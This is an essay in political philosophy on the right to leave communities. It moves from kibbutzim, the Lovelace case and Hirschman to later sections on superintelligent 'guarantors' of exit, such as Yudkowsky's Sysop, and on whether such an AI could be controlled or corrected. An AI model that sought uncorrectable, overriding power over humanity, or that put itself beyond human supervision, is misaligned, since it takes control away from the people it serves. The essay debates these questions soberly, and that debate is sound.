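If members had a right to take their full share, *K*, when they left, it would appear on both sides of Abramitzky's inequality and cancel out, and every high earner would do better by leaving. Common wealth keeps people in the community only because they lose it when they leave. A modest payment, like the few thousand dollars that Spinner-Halev proposed, would weaken this incentive to stay without removing it. Forfeiture therefore supports a way of life that could hardly exist otherwise but also makes leaving much harder, so a court can't protect either the community or the freedom to leave without damaging the other.

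A schism later split Manitoba's roughly one hundred colonies into two nearly equal camps. According to Esau, the leaders eventually agreed that colonies where the two sides were fighting in court would divide their assets in proportion to the number of people on each side. Half of a colony's members could thus get a share of the assets, which the courts had refused to a few expelled men. One reason for the difference is that a faction can keep living communally with its share, whereas a single leaver takes the money out of communal life for good. But a single leaver also has nobody to start again with and probably needs the money more.

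Alexander would tax leavers for their schooling, and Sam would let some states tax their emigrants' incomes. The example of the five separates two purposes such a tax might have. Without the shared good, the top earner gives the others 4 a year by staying, so a tax would have to be at least 4 a year to keep her from leaving. If she left anyway and paid 4, the other four would have 24 to divide, or 6 each, as before. The tax would preserve equal sharing by requiring her to keep contributing after she left.

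A charge for schooling would take less from leavers. Suppose they pay 1 a year towards what their education cost, which leaves the top earner with 9 if she goes. She would still leave if staying were worth only 6 to her, as it is without the shared good, but she would stay if the shared good raised that to 9.5. The charge repays the people who paid for her lessons and may keep those who were undecided, but it can't hold together a group whose members get little else from belonging. It would also fall on people who never asked for the lessons, and even 1 a year could be enough to stop a farmhand who earned 2 from leaving. A tax that began only above a certain income would avoid trapping low earners in this way.

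One of Alexander's critics, who posted on the forum LessWrong as EverythingWrongWithSSC, reads his rules as letting people change communities for their beliefs but not for gain. That distinction seems hard to enforce, because people who move to an island with low taxes may sincerely believe in low taxes.

### What leavers can't carry and others can't replace

Money can't compensate a community for every loss when people leave. Suppose 300 people in a mountain district speak a language found nowhere else, and their school has 20 pupils. Four families with eight children move to the city, and the authorities close the school because 12 pupils are too few. The remaining children grow up speaking the city's language at work and at play. The families who left still know the old language but have almost nobody to speak it with, and the families who stayed will soon have the same problem. An exit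 tax could pay for a teacher, but it couldn't replace the children with whom the remaining pupils spoke the language.

Sacred land presents a similar difficulty. Someone who leaves can't take the shrine along, and no other site can replace it. Those who stay keep the shrine, but if a rite needs six elders and only five remain, they can no longer perform it. A community's ability to govern itself is also fragile, though less obviously so. It depends on people who can keep accounts, settle quarrels and hold office without either side objecting, and a community may need a generation to produce them. If these people also have the best prospects elsewhere, as they did in the kibbutzim, they will tend to be the first to leave when exit is free.

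These losses don't show that anyone has acted wrongly. In a note to *Rights of Exit*, Green distinguishes a culture's survival from its security, meaning protection only from unfair pressure to conform to the majority. If the families leave because city employers refuse to hire people who speak the old language, the district has a complaint against the employers. But if they leave because they like the city, the language may die without anyone having treated its speakers unfairly. The distinction is sound, but people usually move for both kinds of reason, especially when the majority has put all the good jobs in the city.

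The UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1984) concerns a woman who wanted to return to her community, so a right to leave did not help her. Sandra Lovelace grew up on the Tobique Reserve as a registered member of the Maliseet people. In 1970 she married a man who was not an Indian, and under Canada's Indian Act she lost her legal status as an Indian and her band membership, both of which an Indian man who married a non-Indian woman would have kept. When her marriage broke up, she returned to the reserve with her children but had no right to live there, and the band council gave registered Indians priority for housing. By her account, she could stay only because other members of the tribe had threatened to resist with force if the authorities tried to remove her.

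Lovelace's submission listed what she had lost, including the right to inherit her parents' interest in reserve land and to be buried on the reserve. The UN Human Rights Committee set aside most of these losses because they fell outside the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It gave weight to only one, the loss of a life among family and neighbours in an Indian community. Article 27 of the covenant entitles members of minorities to enjoy their culture with the rest of their group. Lovelace could live anywhere else in Canada, but the committee observed that no such community existed outside the Tobique Reserve.

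Canada defended the rule as a protection for reserve land. Nineteenth-century lawmakers had thought non-Indian husbands were more likely to threaten that land than non-Indian wives. In its July 1981 decision, the committee accepted that somebody has to define who may live on a reserve. But it did not think that excluding Lovelace was reasonable, or necessary to preserve the tribe's identity, and it found that Canada had violated Article 27.

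The case is an awkward test of self-rule because the Canadian parliament made the rule. The government said that the rule followed a tradition of tracing descent through men, which Lovelace denied. Green mentions a later Canadian case in which the court accepted anthropologists' evidence that membership by custom had been much more fluid. About 510 Indian women a year married non-Indian men between 1965 and 1978. The rule was also a strange way to protect a people, because it removed roughly 7,000 women from that people in fourteen years, whether or not they wished to leave.

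A guarantor that enforced only the right to leave could not have helped Lovelace, who needed a right to return. A right to return is a claim on the community and takes away part of its control over its membership. Without that right, leaving is also riskier for everyone else. A young Maliseet woman had more to fear from trying another life if she knew that she could never come back.

### A good that people can have only together

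Suppose a rich neighbour annexes the valley. It governs justly, maintains the roads, lets everyone worship as they please and pays the moving costs of anyone who wants to go. Each villager is as free to leave as before, and most are better off. If they have still lost something, self-determination must give them more than a right to leave.

The political philosophers Anna Stilz and Margaret Moore explain what the villagers have lost. Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions they can see as their own joint work, and that even just foreign rule defeats this interest. Moore stresses the relationships among people who have governed a place together and want to continue, and the control that governing together gives them over the conditions of their common life. A person can have either good only as part of a group.

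An individualist can accept nearly all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes rights individuals hold against groups from rights groups hold as groups, and an individualist can describe the annexation using only the first kind. Each villager has lost a say in how the valley is run and the enjoyment of working with the others. Individualists may add, with Kukathas, that groups matter only because of what they do for people, so a group has no interest of its own that could outweigh a member's wish to leave. Stilz and Moore also explain the value of self-rule largely by what it does for the people who share in it, so the two sides are closer than their different terms make them seem.

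Disagreement is most likely when a departure would end the shared life. Suppose a valley has exactly the six elders its rite requires, and one of them wants to move to the coast. The other residents have a real interest in her staying, and she may owe them notice, an explanation and some help in training a successor. But it doesn't follow that they may force her to stay. The shared good consists partly in people taking part willingly, so an elder who performed the rite under guard wouldn't restore what they had. This seems to settle the matter for goods that depend on willing participation, but it is less decisive for a flood wall, which works just as well if the people who maintain it resent the work.

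### Whether the threat of leaving helps those who protest

Free exit can make it harder for the people who stay in a badly run community to change it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman noted that Nigeria's railways did not improve when lorries began to take their customers. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, were the first to switch, and the railways could rely on public money to cover the loss.

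The valley's council could benefit in the same way. Suppose 55 of its 100 voters want to keep the ban on work on the holy day and 45 want to end it. If 25 of the 45 move to the city, the remaining reformers lose by 55 to 20. Reformers who stay because they are old, poor or attached to the place are then less likely to get the ban lifted.

The threat of leaving can also strengthen protest. If the 45 pay half the tithe and the council believes they will go, it has a good reason to compromise. Hirschman thought this worked best when people could leave but felt enough loyalty to argue first. The threat does little if nobody believes it, or if the majority would be glad to lose the people making it.

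Hirschman later found both effects in the history of East Germany. More than two million people had left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and for decades afterwards it got rid of dissidents by letting them go or expelling them. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped that way. This time the departures encouraged the people who remained. Demonstrators in Leipzig chanted that they were staying, and within weeks the government had fallen. The number and speed of the departures probably made the difference, since a government can ignore people leaving a few at a time more easily than a sudden mass departure that everyone sees on television.

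In *Exit and Voice*, Carson argues from the libertarian left that exit can't replace a say in decisions, however well it works as a threat. A workplace, a local power grid or a shared house needs a single policy. If the people who use it don't decide together, the owner decides, and everyone else can submit or leave. Carson doesn't object to exit itself and wants people to act without anyone's permission wherever they can. Carson's argument applies most directly to Nozick's privately owned towns. It may also explain why Robbett's students did much better when they could vote as well as move, since a vote let them repair the group they were in.

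### Communities of one or two

EverythingWrongWithSSC thinks that Alexander's archipelago would break up long before anyone protested. The critic argues that even strict moralists tend to exempt themselves from their own rules, and that the most principled monarchist imagines being on or near the throne. If everyone's highest right is to leave and start again, any quarrel or threatened punishment will prompt someone to leave for a new island, until most communities have only one or two people.

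The five who share their income end up in that condition when they have nothing else in common. If they also share a good worth 3.5, four of them stay together. Whether an archipelago would break up therefore depends on how much people gain from living together and on whether the companions they want also want them. The same critic gives a reason communities might stay together. Alexander's colonies have to support themselves, and people used to modern comforts would need very large ones. The critic counts this as a second objection, because people might then put up with oppression to keep the goods a large community produced. Both objections could be right about different islands, but not about the same island at the same time.

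Some LessWrong commenters objected that the critic was testing a thought experiment as if it were a plan, when Alexander had meant it as a way to judge whether a policy moves a society towards the archipelago or away from it. That is a fair answer to the complaint that no wizard exists, but it doesn't address fraying, which could affect any society that made leaving much easier.

The kibbutzim also offer some evidence on this. Most had between 200 and 600 members, and free exit did not reduce them to scattered households. But Abramitzky reports that the most radical reforms effectively turned some of them into capitalist neighbourhoods. Families stayed in the same houses but stopped sharing most of their income. A community can weaken without anyone moving away if it gives up the rules its members find most burdensome, until membership requires very little of them.

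### Barriers that keep members in

A community that fears dissolving in this way may try to protect itself. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, considers how this could go wrong in a world with very advanced AI. The essay takes up Nozick's idea of a utopia made of many utopias and describes any such world by two variables. Cultural integrity is how well communities keep their values and pass them on to newcomers and children. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross from one community to another. Together they give four possible futures:

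| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their character | *Meta-dystopian enclosure*: every community is sealed, and nobody can move | *Meta-utopian uplift*: many cultures last, and people can move among them |
| Cultures lose their character | *Cultural collapse*: communities forget what they were and can't learn from others | *Mono-cultural takeover*: one culture spreads until it replaces the rest |

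Ramsahoye favours the future with open borders and lasting cultures, but doubts it would survive by itself. Mountains and seas once kept cultures apart, but modern communications have removed most of that protection. AI could produce propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses, which would give communities good reason to filter what their members saw and turn away strangers who might bring foreign ideas.

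Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote the essay's section on what it calls the Symmetry Problem, argues that these defences also do harm. A community that closes its borders and filters its news to keep its culture also traps its members, silences its dissenters and stops learning from anyone else. If it opens up again, it exposes itself to whichever culture spreads best. Aggarwal thinks avoiding both outcomes depends on whether defences can be selective, and treats this as an open question.

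It seems easy enough to build a gate that lets everyone out and almost nobody in. Information is harder to control, because the same broadcast that might undermine the valley's faith would also tell the farmer about the city. A filter could remove lies designed for a particular listener and let honest reports through, but somebody would have to tell them apart, and a council that wanted to keep its members would be a poor judge.

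If every community lets members leave but keeps newcomers out, people can still be trapped, because each rule against newcomers removes one possible home for everyone else. Alexander's capital would still admit the farmer, but it would not help someone who wanted to leave one demanding faith for another, because the only communities practising the second faith would have shut out newcomers to preserve it.

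## The authority that guarantees exit and whether anyone can leave it

If the valley's council won't let the farmer leave, a stronger authority has to make it, such as the government of the surrounding country. But the country might close its own borders, and then an authority stronger than the country would have to open them. Every authority that can guarantee exit from the communities below it is another community that people may need to leave. The search for a guarantor therefore moves up to larger communities, much as claims to self-determination move down to smaller ones. It ends only at an authority that can override every community and that nobody can override. Nobody could force that authority to let people leave, although it might agree if they asked.

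Nobody has yet lived under an authority that could guarantee exit from any community. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to let people leave, but a state that ignores it may face nothing worse than criticism. A superintelligence that could enforce rules on any community would turn this legal right into a real guarantee. But nobody could leave the superintelligence's own authority, because anyone who left a community would still be under it wherever they went.

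### A layer that nobody can leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares hopes for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In one family of proposals, which it calls liberal pluralist futures, no one may impose their values on others, however wise they are, and the right to leave enforces this. The survey argues that guaranteeing this right against any community or ruler requires an authority that can override them all and that nobody can leave. It calls this authority a "non-exitable enforcement layer".

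According to the survey, the problem probably isn't fatal, because classical liberalism already has the same problem. A woman in an ordinary liberal country can leave her church or her employer because the police would stop anyone who tried to hold her. She can't opt out of the police's authority, but few people think this makes her right to leave the church a sham.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. There are nearly two hundred states, and someone who can't bear one can sometimes move to another. Liberal states also need their citizens' taxes and votes, which gives governments a reason to treat them decently, whereas a superintelligence might need nothing from anyone. The survey acknowledges that the problem is more serious after AGI, when the framework may have to restrain parties of vastly different capability, and that exit rights don't enforce themselves. In a world so rich that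 fighting is never worthwhile, self-interest might keep people cooperating, but a council that wants to keep the farmer has no similar reason to let her go.

Several guarantors of equal strength could each shelter people who fled from the others, which is worth a great deal, but they couldn't guarantee that anyone would get out. West Germany took in East Germans, but after 1961 the Berlin Wall stood in their way, and West Germany could not safely take it down. A guarantor that could free captives from another by force would not be its equal, so among equals, captives have to escape on their own.

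### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described a guarantor of this kind. He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would be a superintelligence that served as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and later for all of human space. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, except use it on others without their consent. People argued about the idea that year on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology discussed the future.

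Yudkowsky arrived at this idea by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in independent communities called polises. He saw two dangers. If defence is stronger than attack, the rulers of one polis could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could break in. This is Kukathas's Federation of Liberty on a far larger scale. If attack is stronger, a single aggressor could conquer everyone not already protected by a superintelligence, and he thought one would eventually appear if new superintelligences kept founding polises.

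The second danger grows with the number of superintelligences. If each new one has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, among the first hundred and over 99% among the first five hundred. The 1% is invented, and the argument fails if the older polises can stop a newcomer or if the chance falls quickly enough as people learn to build safer systems. Neither danger would arise under a Sysop. Communities could still run by very different rules, as "Sysop skins" on the underlying system, but the system would intervene if anyone tried to create and abuse another mind.

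Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected that the Sysop would take away his control of his own property. His own tiny machines would build him a computer out of his own matter, and the Sysop would then tell him that he couldn't use it as he wished. He thought most of the problems in history came from people trying to control resources that belonged to others. He saw a choice between living free at the risk of destruction and living in a cage, safe from almost everything, and he chose freedom. He conceded that either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

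Another member of the list, Justin Corwin, asked why he couldn't run away. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that any starship would have to be made of matter from the solar system, all of which the Sysop would already pervade. The Sysop would probably pervade Corwin too, unless he still had an unmodified biological body, and anything he built on arrival would extend it further. Yudkowsky expected that people would never notice any of this until they tried to harm somebody. A person could therefore leave any community or planet, but not the Sysop that guaranteed the right to leave.

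Yudkowsky had challenged his critics to name one concrete thing they ought to be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, answered with three questions. Could he leave the Sysop and everyone else for good, in a universe of his own? Could a friend come too? And could everyone agree to leave the Sysop together? He was nervous because the Sysop would have to out-think any group of people who might conspire against it. As they grew more intelligent, it would have to grow too, perhaps forever, and if it went wrong along the way, nobody could correct it.

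Yudkowsky replied that evening but didn't answer the three questions individually. He thought a catastrophe big enough to break the arrangement was totally implausible. If one happened anyway, he said, the superintelligence would conclude that being a Sysop no longer served people and would stop. Fehlinger could then leave in a lifeboat, "Sysop-free", and perhaps torture and child abuse would return to the universe, but the alternative would have been extinction. This lets people leave only in an emergency, as judged by the superintelligence. In ordinary times, Fehlinger's questions seem to have the same answer as Corwin's.

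Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as his prediction of what a benevolent superintelligence would choose, not as something programmers should build. He said the superintelligence would choose differently if it found that a Sysop was unnecessary or wouldn't help. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists beliefs that would lead a superintelligence to favour many independent civilisations, such as that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that it is morally unacceptable to implement any one underlying moral rule. Yudkowsky described all of these as factual statements. The first may be, but the second is a moral claim, and a people that held it could hardly settle the matter with a superintelligence by examining evidence.

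The argument resumed that August, when a member who signed as Reason asked what would stop a group from using its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and rule itself without freedom. Atkins (2001), arguing the Singularity Institute's side in *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, replied that the Sysop would stop them. He denied that this was coercion, because the only coercion came from people who wanted to coerce others. He added that anyone who wanted the Sysop gone could still persuade it that leaving was the best thing to do.

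Atkins's answer deals well with people who want to set up a private hell, but less well with willing adults who want no authority above them, are coercing nobody and have not yet harmed anyone. The Sysop would stop them only because of what they or their descendants might do later.

Atkins had also asked what stable future was possible other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, doubted that these were the only choices, and preferred a messy world in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who can't rule well without knowing what everyone wants. He argued that to know this, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the rest of society combined, and grow whenever society did. A guarantor that protected only exit would need to know much less, because people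 who wanted to leave could tell it, but it would still have to look for people who couldn't.

### A galaxy without AGI

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a post signed "kh", proposes letting people leave almost completely. "Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself. Everyone now alive could choose to move to a galaxy where AGI was banned forever. Those who did would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nothing outside the galaxy could affect it, and its people probably couldn't see what happened elsewhere. kh suggests choosing a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe would cut it off.

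The separation would hold whatever happened inside. Nobody would intervene if the people there were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases, became fascist, or ran a vast torture operation. kh takes more care than most designers of exit over how people decide to go. No AI may manipulate them, anyone who has already manipulated them should undo it as far as possible, and ideally the version of each person who lived before AGI would make the choice.

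In a note, kh admits that the galaxy would not be quite free of AGI, because something has to enforce the ban and would plausibly have to remain more capable than the people there forever. So the settlers would have left every guarantor except one, an extremely capable AI with a single task. kh also considers giving these AIs more tasks, such as preventing unwanted deaths or acting as wardens of a democracy, but asks without answering what they should do if the people want to change the democracy.

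kh considers a single galaxy a modest request, since there may be about ten reachable galaxies for each person alive. kh thinks a future has failed massively if anyone controls less than a thousandth of an equal share, which is a hundredth of a galaxy, so a hundred people together should be able to claim a whole one. This gives the downward regress a minimum size again, though a generous one. kh doesn't expect a self-improving AI to honour any of this, and offers the proposal mainly to make optimists think about what such an AI would have to get right for trillions of years.

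One reader replied that humanity would fracture into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person wanted, and would lose something valuable in its unity. The reader wanted to protect people from unwanted AI without making them choose between perfect isolation and being dragged into the future. kh partly agrees, saying that people probably need to live and form their values together. One variant in the post would soften the loss by letting each person split into two copies, one that leaves and one that stays. The farmer's mother would still have a daughter with her, but the copy who left would lose her mother.

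The reader's complaint is made on behalf of humanity, the largest group there is. If humanity has a common life worth preserving, each departure weakens it, as each family that moved to the city weakened the mountain district's language. That gives people a reason to stay in touch, but it seems too weak to justify keeping anyone from going, since hardly anyone takes part in the common life of eight billion people the way a villager takes part in the life of a village.

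### Children born outside the guarantee

Yudkowsky expected that nobody could leave the guarantor in ordinary times, whereas kh would let everyone now alive leave almost all of it. Together, these positions suggest a conflict that none of these writers states in general terms, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose all 300 adults in the valley ask the guarantor to withdraw so that they can govern themselves with no authority above them. If it agrees, a girl born there ten years later will have no one to help her if the council locks her in when she is twenty. Her parents gave up the guarantee, but she never agreed to that. kh's galaxy has the same difficulty, since the post offers the choice to "each current human" and cuts their descendants off from everywhere else.

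If the guarantor refuses to let communities leave its authority, no community can have the final say over its own affairs, whether it is a village or a nation of a billion, even if none of its members object. The conflict would remain however benevolent the guarantor was. To guarantee that a girl can leave her community, the guarantor must be able to override the community's council, which means the council is still under its authority.

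Adults who left and later changed their minds would also have no guarantee. But they chose to leave, and someone who thinks, as Nozick did, that people may sign away their freedom can accept that result. This argument doesn't apply to the girl, because she didn't make that choice.

Several compromises are possible:

| Rule | A child born in the community | What the community can't have |
|---|---|---|
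| No group may leave the guarantor | Can always go | The final say over its members |
| Any group may leave if all its adults agree | Has no guaranteed exit | It can have everything |
| Only groups that will have no children may leave | Doesn't exist | A next generation, unless it recruits one |
| A group may leave for fifteen years | Is under the guarantee again before she grows up | Control over when its independence ends |
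| A group may leave, but the guarantor returns for anyone who asks to go | Can go if she can send word | The power to keep people in |

The last of these looks the most attractive, because the valley would keep its land, tithe and holy day, and the guarantor would stay away until somebody called for it. But a community under this rule has hardly left the guarantor, which still overrides it on the one subject where they are likely to disagree.

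Fehlinger's third question suggests another possibility, in which no single group may leave but humanity as a whole may dismiss the guarantor or change its rules. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* considers something similar. It says that protecting people's options forever may require making the protection permanent, which is itself a way of imposing values. A note in the paper offers a partial answer, which is to treat the framework like a constitution that people can amend if enough of them agree, though it adds that a rule can be so hard to change that it is permanent in practice.

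Advocates of such frameworks tend to want both openness and stability. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues for a society that keeps many futures open while it works out what is best, and counts Nozick's and Alexander's designs as possible examples. He also wants its structures to be hard to overturn. An amendment rule has to balance these aims, and it makes humanity as a whole the deciding unit. The valley's 300 adults would need billions of strangers to agree with them, and if they did, the next generation everywhere would be in the girl's position.

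The girl seems to have the better claim if the guarantor is reliable and does little beyond guaranteeing exit. Without that guarantee she would lose any chance of another life, while with it the valley would lose only the power to hold people who want to go. The valley's case improves if the guarantor might fail badly. Sandberg warned that a Sysop could meet a threat it hadn't foreseen and that everyone might die because it had not let them disperse. Communities beyond its reach would then protect the species against that risk, but the children born in them would have no guaranteed way to leave.

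### Peoples who never chose the rule

Critics can object that universal exit imposes individualism. Suppose the people of the valley believe that a person belongs to her kin, including the dead, and that nobody living can release her. A guarantor that flies the farmer out treats membership as hers to give up, which is the city's view. The survey acknowledges that people dispute where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins. Liberal states already face this question over religious schooling, family practices and how communities punish their members. According to the survey, it will probably be harder when the outsider who intervenes is far more capable than the community.

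One reply is that the guarantee doesn't interfere with the valley's beliefs. The council may still call the farmer a member who has strayed, keep her place at the table and pray for her return, but it may not stop her from leaving. Another reply is that the authority can't be neutral, because when the farmer wants to leave and the council wants to keep her, an authority that doesn't intervene in effect lets the council win.

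Both points are sound, but neither shows that the farmer should be free to leave. If she really belongs to her kin, letting her go wrongs them. The guarantee of exit is easiest to defend to a people that justified its own independence by consent, because it can't easily claim that nobody may rule it without its agreement and then rule the farmer without hers. A people that appealed instead to the value of its culture, as Margalit and Raz would, hasn't committed itself to letting her leave.

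The survey's author prefers liberal pluralism and admits that choosing it may itself lock in a value. If something has to be permanent, the author argues, it should be the framework that keeps the most options open, because mistakes made under it can still be corrected. Many mistakes can be, but a language that dies because its young speakers left does not come back when people regret it. A world that made exit universal could lose many communities this way before anyone decided it had gone too far.

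The guarantee also becomes less neutral as it becomes more effective, because effective exit requires the guarantor to have some say over what children learn. According to the survey, the guarantor would have to control which digital minds people may create, to stop them from building ones that never want to leave, and somebody would have to decide which designs were acceptable.

### A guarantor nobody elected

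A landlord who runs a town without elections can tell residents who complain that they are free to move, and so can Alexander's kings and Kukathas's elders. The guarantor can't, because nobody can move away from it. If freedom to leave excuses a ruler from giving people a vote, the guarantor needs elections or some substitute more than any community beneath it does, but none of the three designs provides either.

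Stanger (2026) makes a similar complaint about present-day AI in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*. The essay argues that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of a new constitution, because people increasingly read, deliberate and decide through their systems, and that those who live inside these systems have "no exit and no voice". People can still switch off a chatbot, so the description fits a future guarantor better than it fits most current products. But if a guarantor developed from such systems, whoever wrote their rules might have decided what it would enforce before anyone proposed a vote.

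Atkins's procedure for removing the Sysop gives people a voice of a kind, since anyone may try to persuade the Sysop, but this is only a right of petition and the Sysop still decides. When a member of the list pointed out that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky answered that the question was how far one expected it to decide correctly. This may be enough for someone who only wants good decisions, but the people Stilz describes value institutions as their own joint work, and a correct decision that somebody else made for them doesn't give them that.

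*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* offers another substitute for a vote. Yudkowsky wanted the superintelligence's values to rest on what nearly all human beings share, not on its programmers' personalities. A majority of humanity, as modelled by the AI, would settle any remaining disagreement. If 95% think it fair to divide something equally, and the other 5% each think it fairer to have the entire solar system, the 95% prevail. This method counts everyone as an individual, regardless of what people they belong to, so the Cree would have as much weight as any other 18,000 or so people. The AI would also predict what people would agree to without asking them.

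Goldstein and Salib would rely on real votes. Their August 2026 paper, *Liberalism Forever*, argues that markets and democracy can govern even a civilisation spread across many galaxies. They imagine planets that mostly govern themselves within a hierarchy of federations, with weaker rules in federations that have wider membership. At the widest level, communities would agree only to the ground rules they need to deal with one another peacefully. Goldstein and Salib worry that plans such as MacAskill's sound liberal in the abstract but may become illiberal in practice, and they value democracy partly because it lets people correct mistakes.

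A right to leave could be one of those ground rules, and a superintelligence employed by the federation could enforce it. This guarantor would have few powers, and the member peoples would have authorised it and could instruct it. That answers much of the complaint about representation. But a people that never signed is either outside the federation, where its children have no guarantee, or bound by a rule it didn't accept. Somebody also has to decide which peoples can authorise the guarantor, and Quebec and the Cree would each want to sign for the same land.

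A vote by individuals avoids that last difficulty. Choosing an electorate was hard in 1995 because every possible electorate left out people with a claim to be included or contained people who rejected the unit. The guarantor may be the only government whose electorate is obvious, because it rules everyone. Under the principle that all who must obey should have a say, everyone gets a vote and there is no boundary to dispute.

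Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters who reproduce easily could break majority voting. If 1,000 people split 600 to 400, a single digital mind on the losing side could reverse the result by making 201 copies of itself, bringing the minority to 601. Even a fair majority could vote to stop people from leaving, or to make the guarantor enforce the majority's religion. The guarantee is safe from this only if an ordinary vote can't change certain rules, but that removes some of the say the vote was meant to give people.

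### Whether a kind guarantor dominates

Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, would object to the guarantor even if it were benevolent, had nearly everyone's approval and interfered only to let people leave. They hold that a person is unfree whenever somebody has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not they use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The objection is especially awkward for liberal pluralists, who, according to the survey, start from the principle that nobody should dominate anybody and apply it above all to superintelligent AI.

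Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, thought this worry came from imagining the Sysop as a tribal chief. Humans have good reason to fear other human minds, because evolution gave many of them a taste for power. A mind without that taste could be as reliable a safeguard as a law of physics. He compared the Sysop with Worley's "Unix" version, in which the controlling process isn't conscious, and with a third version in which a superintelligence quietly alters physics so that nobody can hurt anyone without consent. He asked what difference it makes which version is real if people are equally safe in all three. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly notes that humans obey physics down to the smallest detail, yet physics doesn't coerce their will. A superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims.

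Unlike gravity, however, the Sysop in Yudkowsky's account can change its mind. It would stop being a Sysop if it concluded that people would be better off as a result. This flexibility is meant to protect people against a rule that turns out to be wrong, but it also makes their freedom depend on what the superintelligence concludes, which is the dependence that republicans object to. A guarantor that could never change its mind would be more like physics, but then Fehlinger's fear of an error that nobody can correct would fully apply.

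Giving the guarantor fewer powers helps less than it might seem, because it would still be able to exceed them. Even kh's single-purpose enforcer would have to be stronger than everyone else in its galaxy, forever. The list of permitted powers would also tend to grow. According to the survey, liberal pluralists would object if one way of life displaced all the others through competitive pressure strong enough to amount to coercion. A guarantor that acted on this objection would have to judge which cultures had won fairly, which is a much larger job than letting people leave.

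A better protection would be to let the superintelligence that guarantees exit act only when a person asks to leave, and to let people outside it see what it has done and change its instructions. Republican political theorists accept that a state need not dominate its citizens if they control it. The same could hold for a superintelligence if people really controlled it. Such control would be hard to arrange, and even harder to verify, because a superintelligence can out-think any group of people supervising it.

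The farmer and the council will probably never agree about whether the guarantor dominates them. The farmer already lives under a council that can stop her from leaving and might do so. The guarantor would be a more distant power that could do far worse, but so far it has only helped people leave, so she gains if she has good reason to trust it. The council, which nobody could overrule before, would now be subject to the guarantor, and its members would be freer only if they think they too might one day want to leave.
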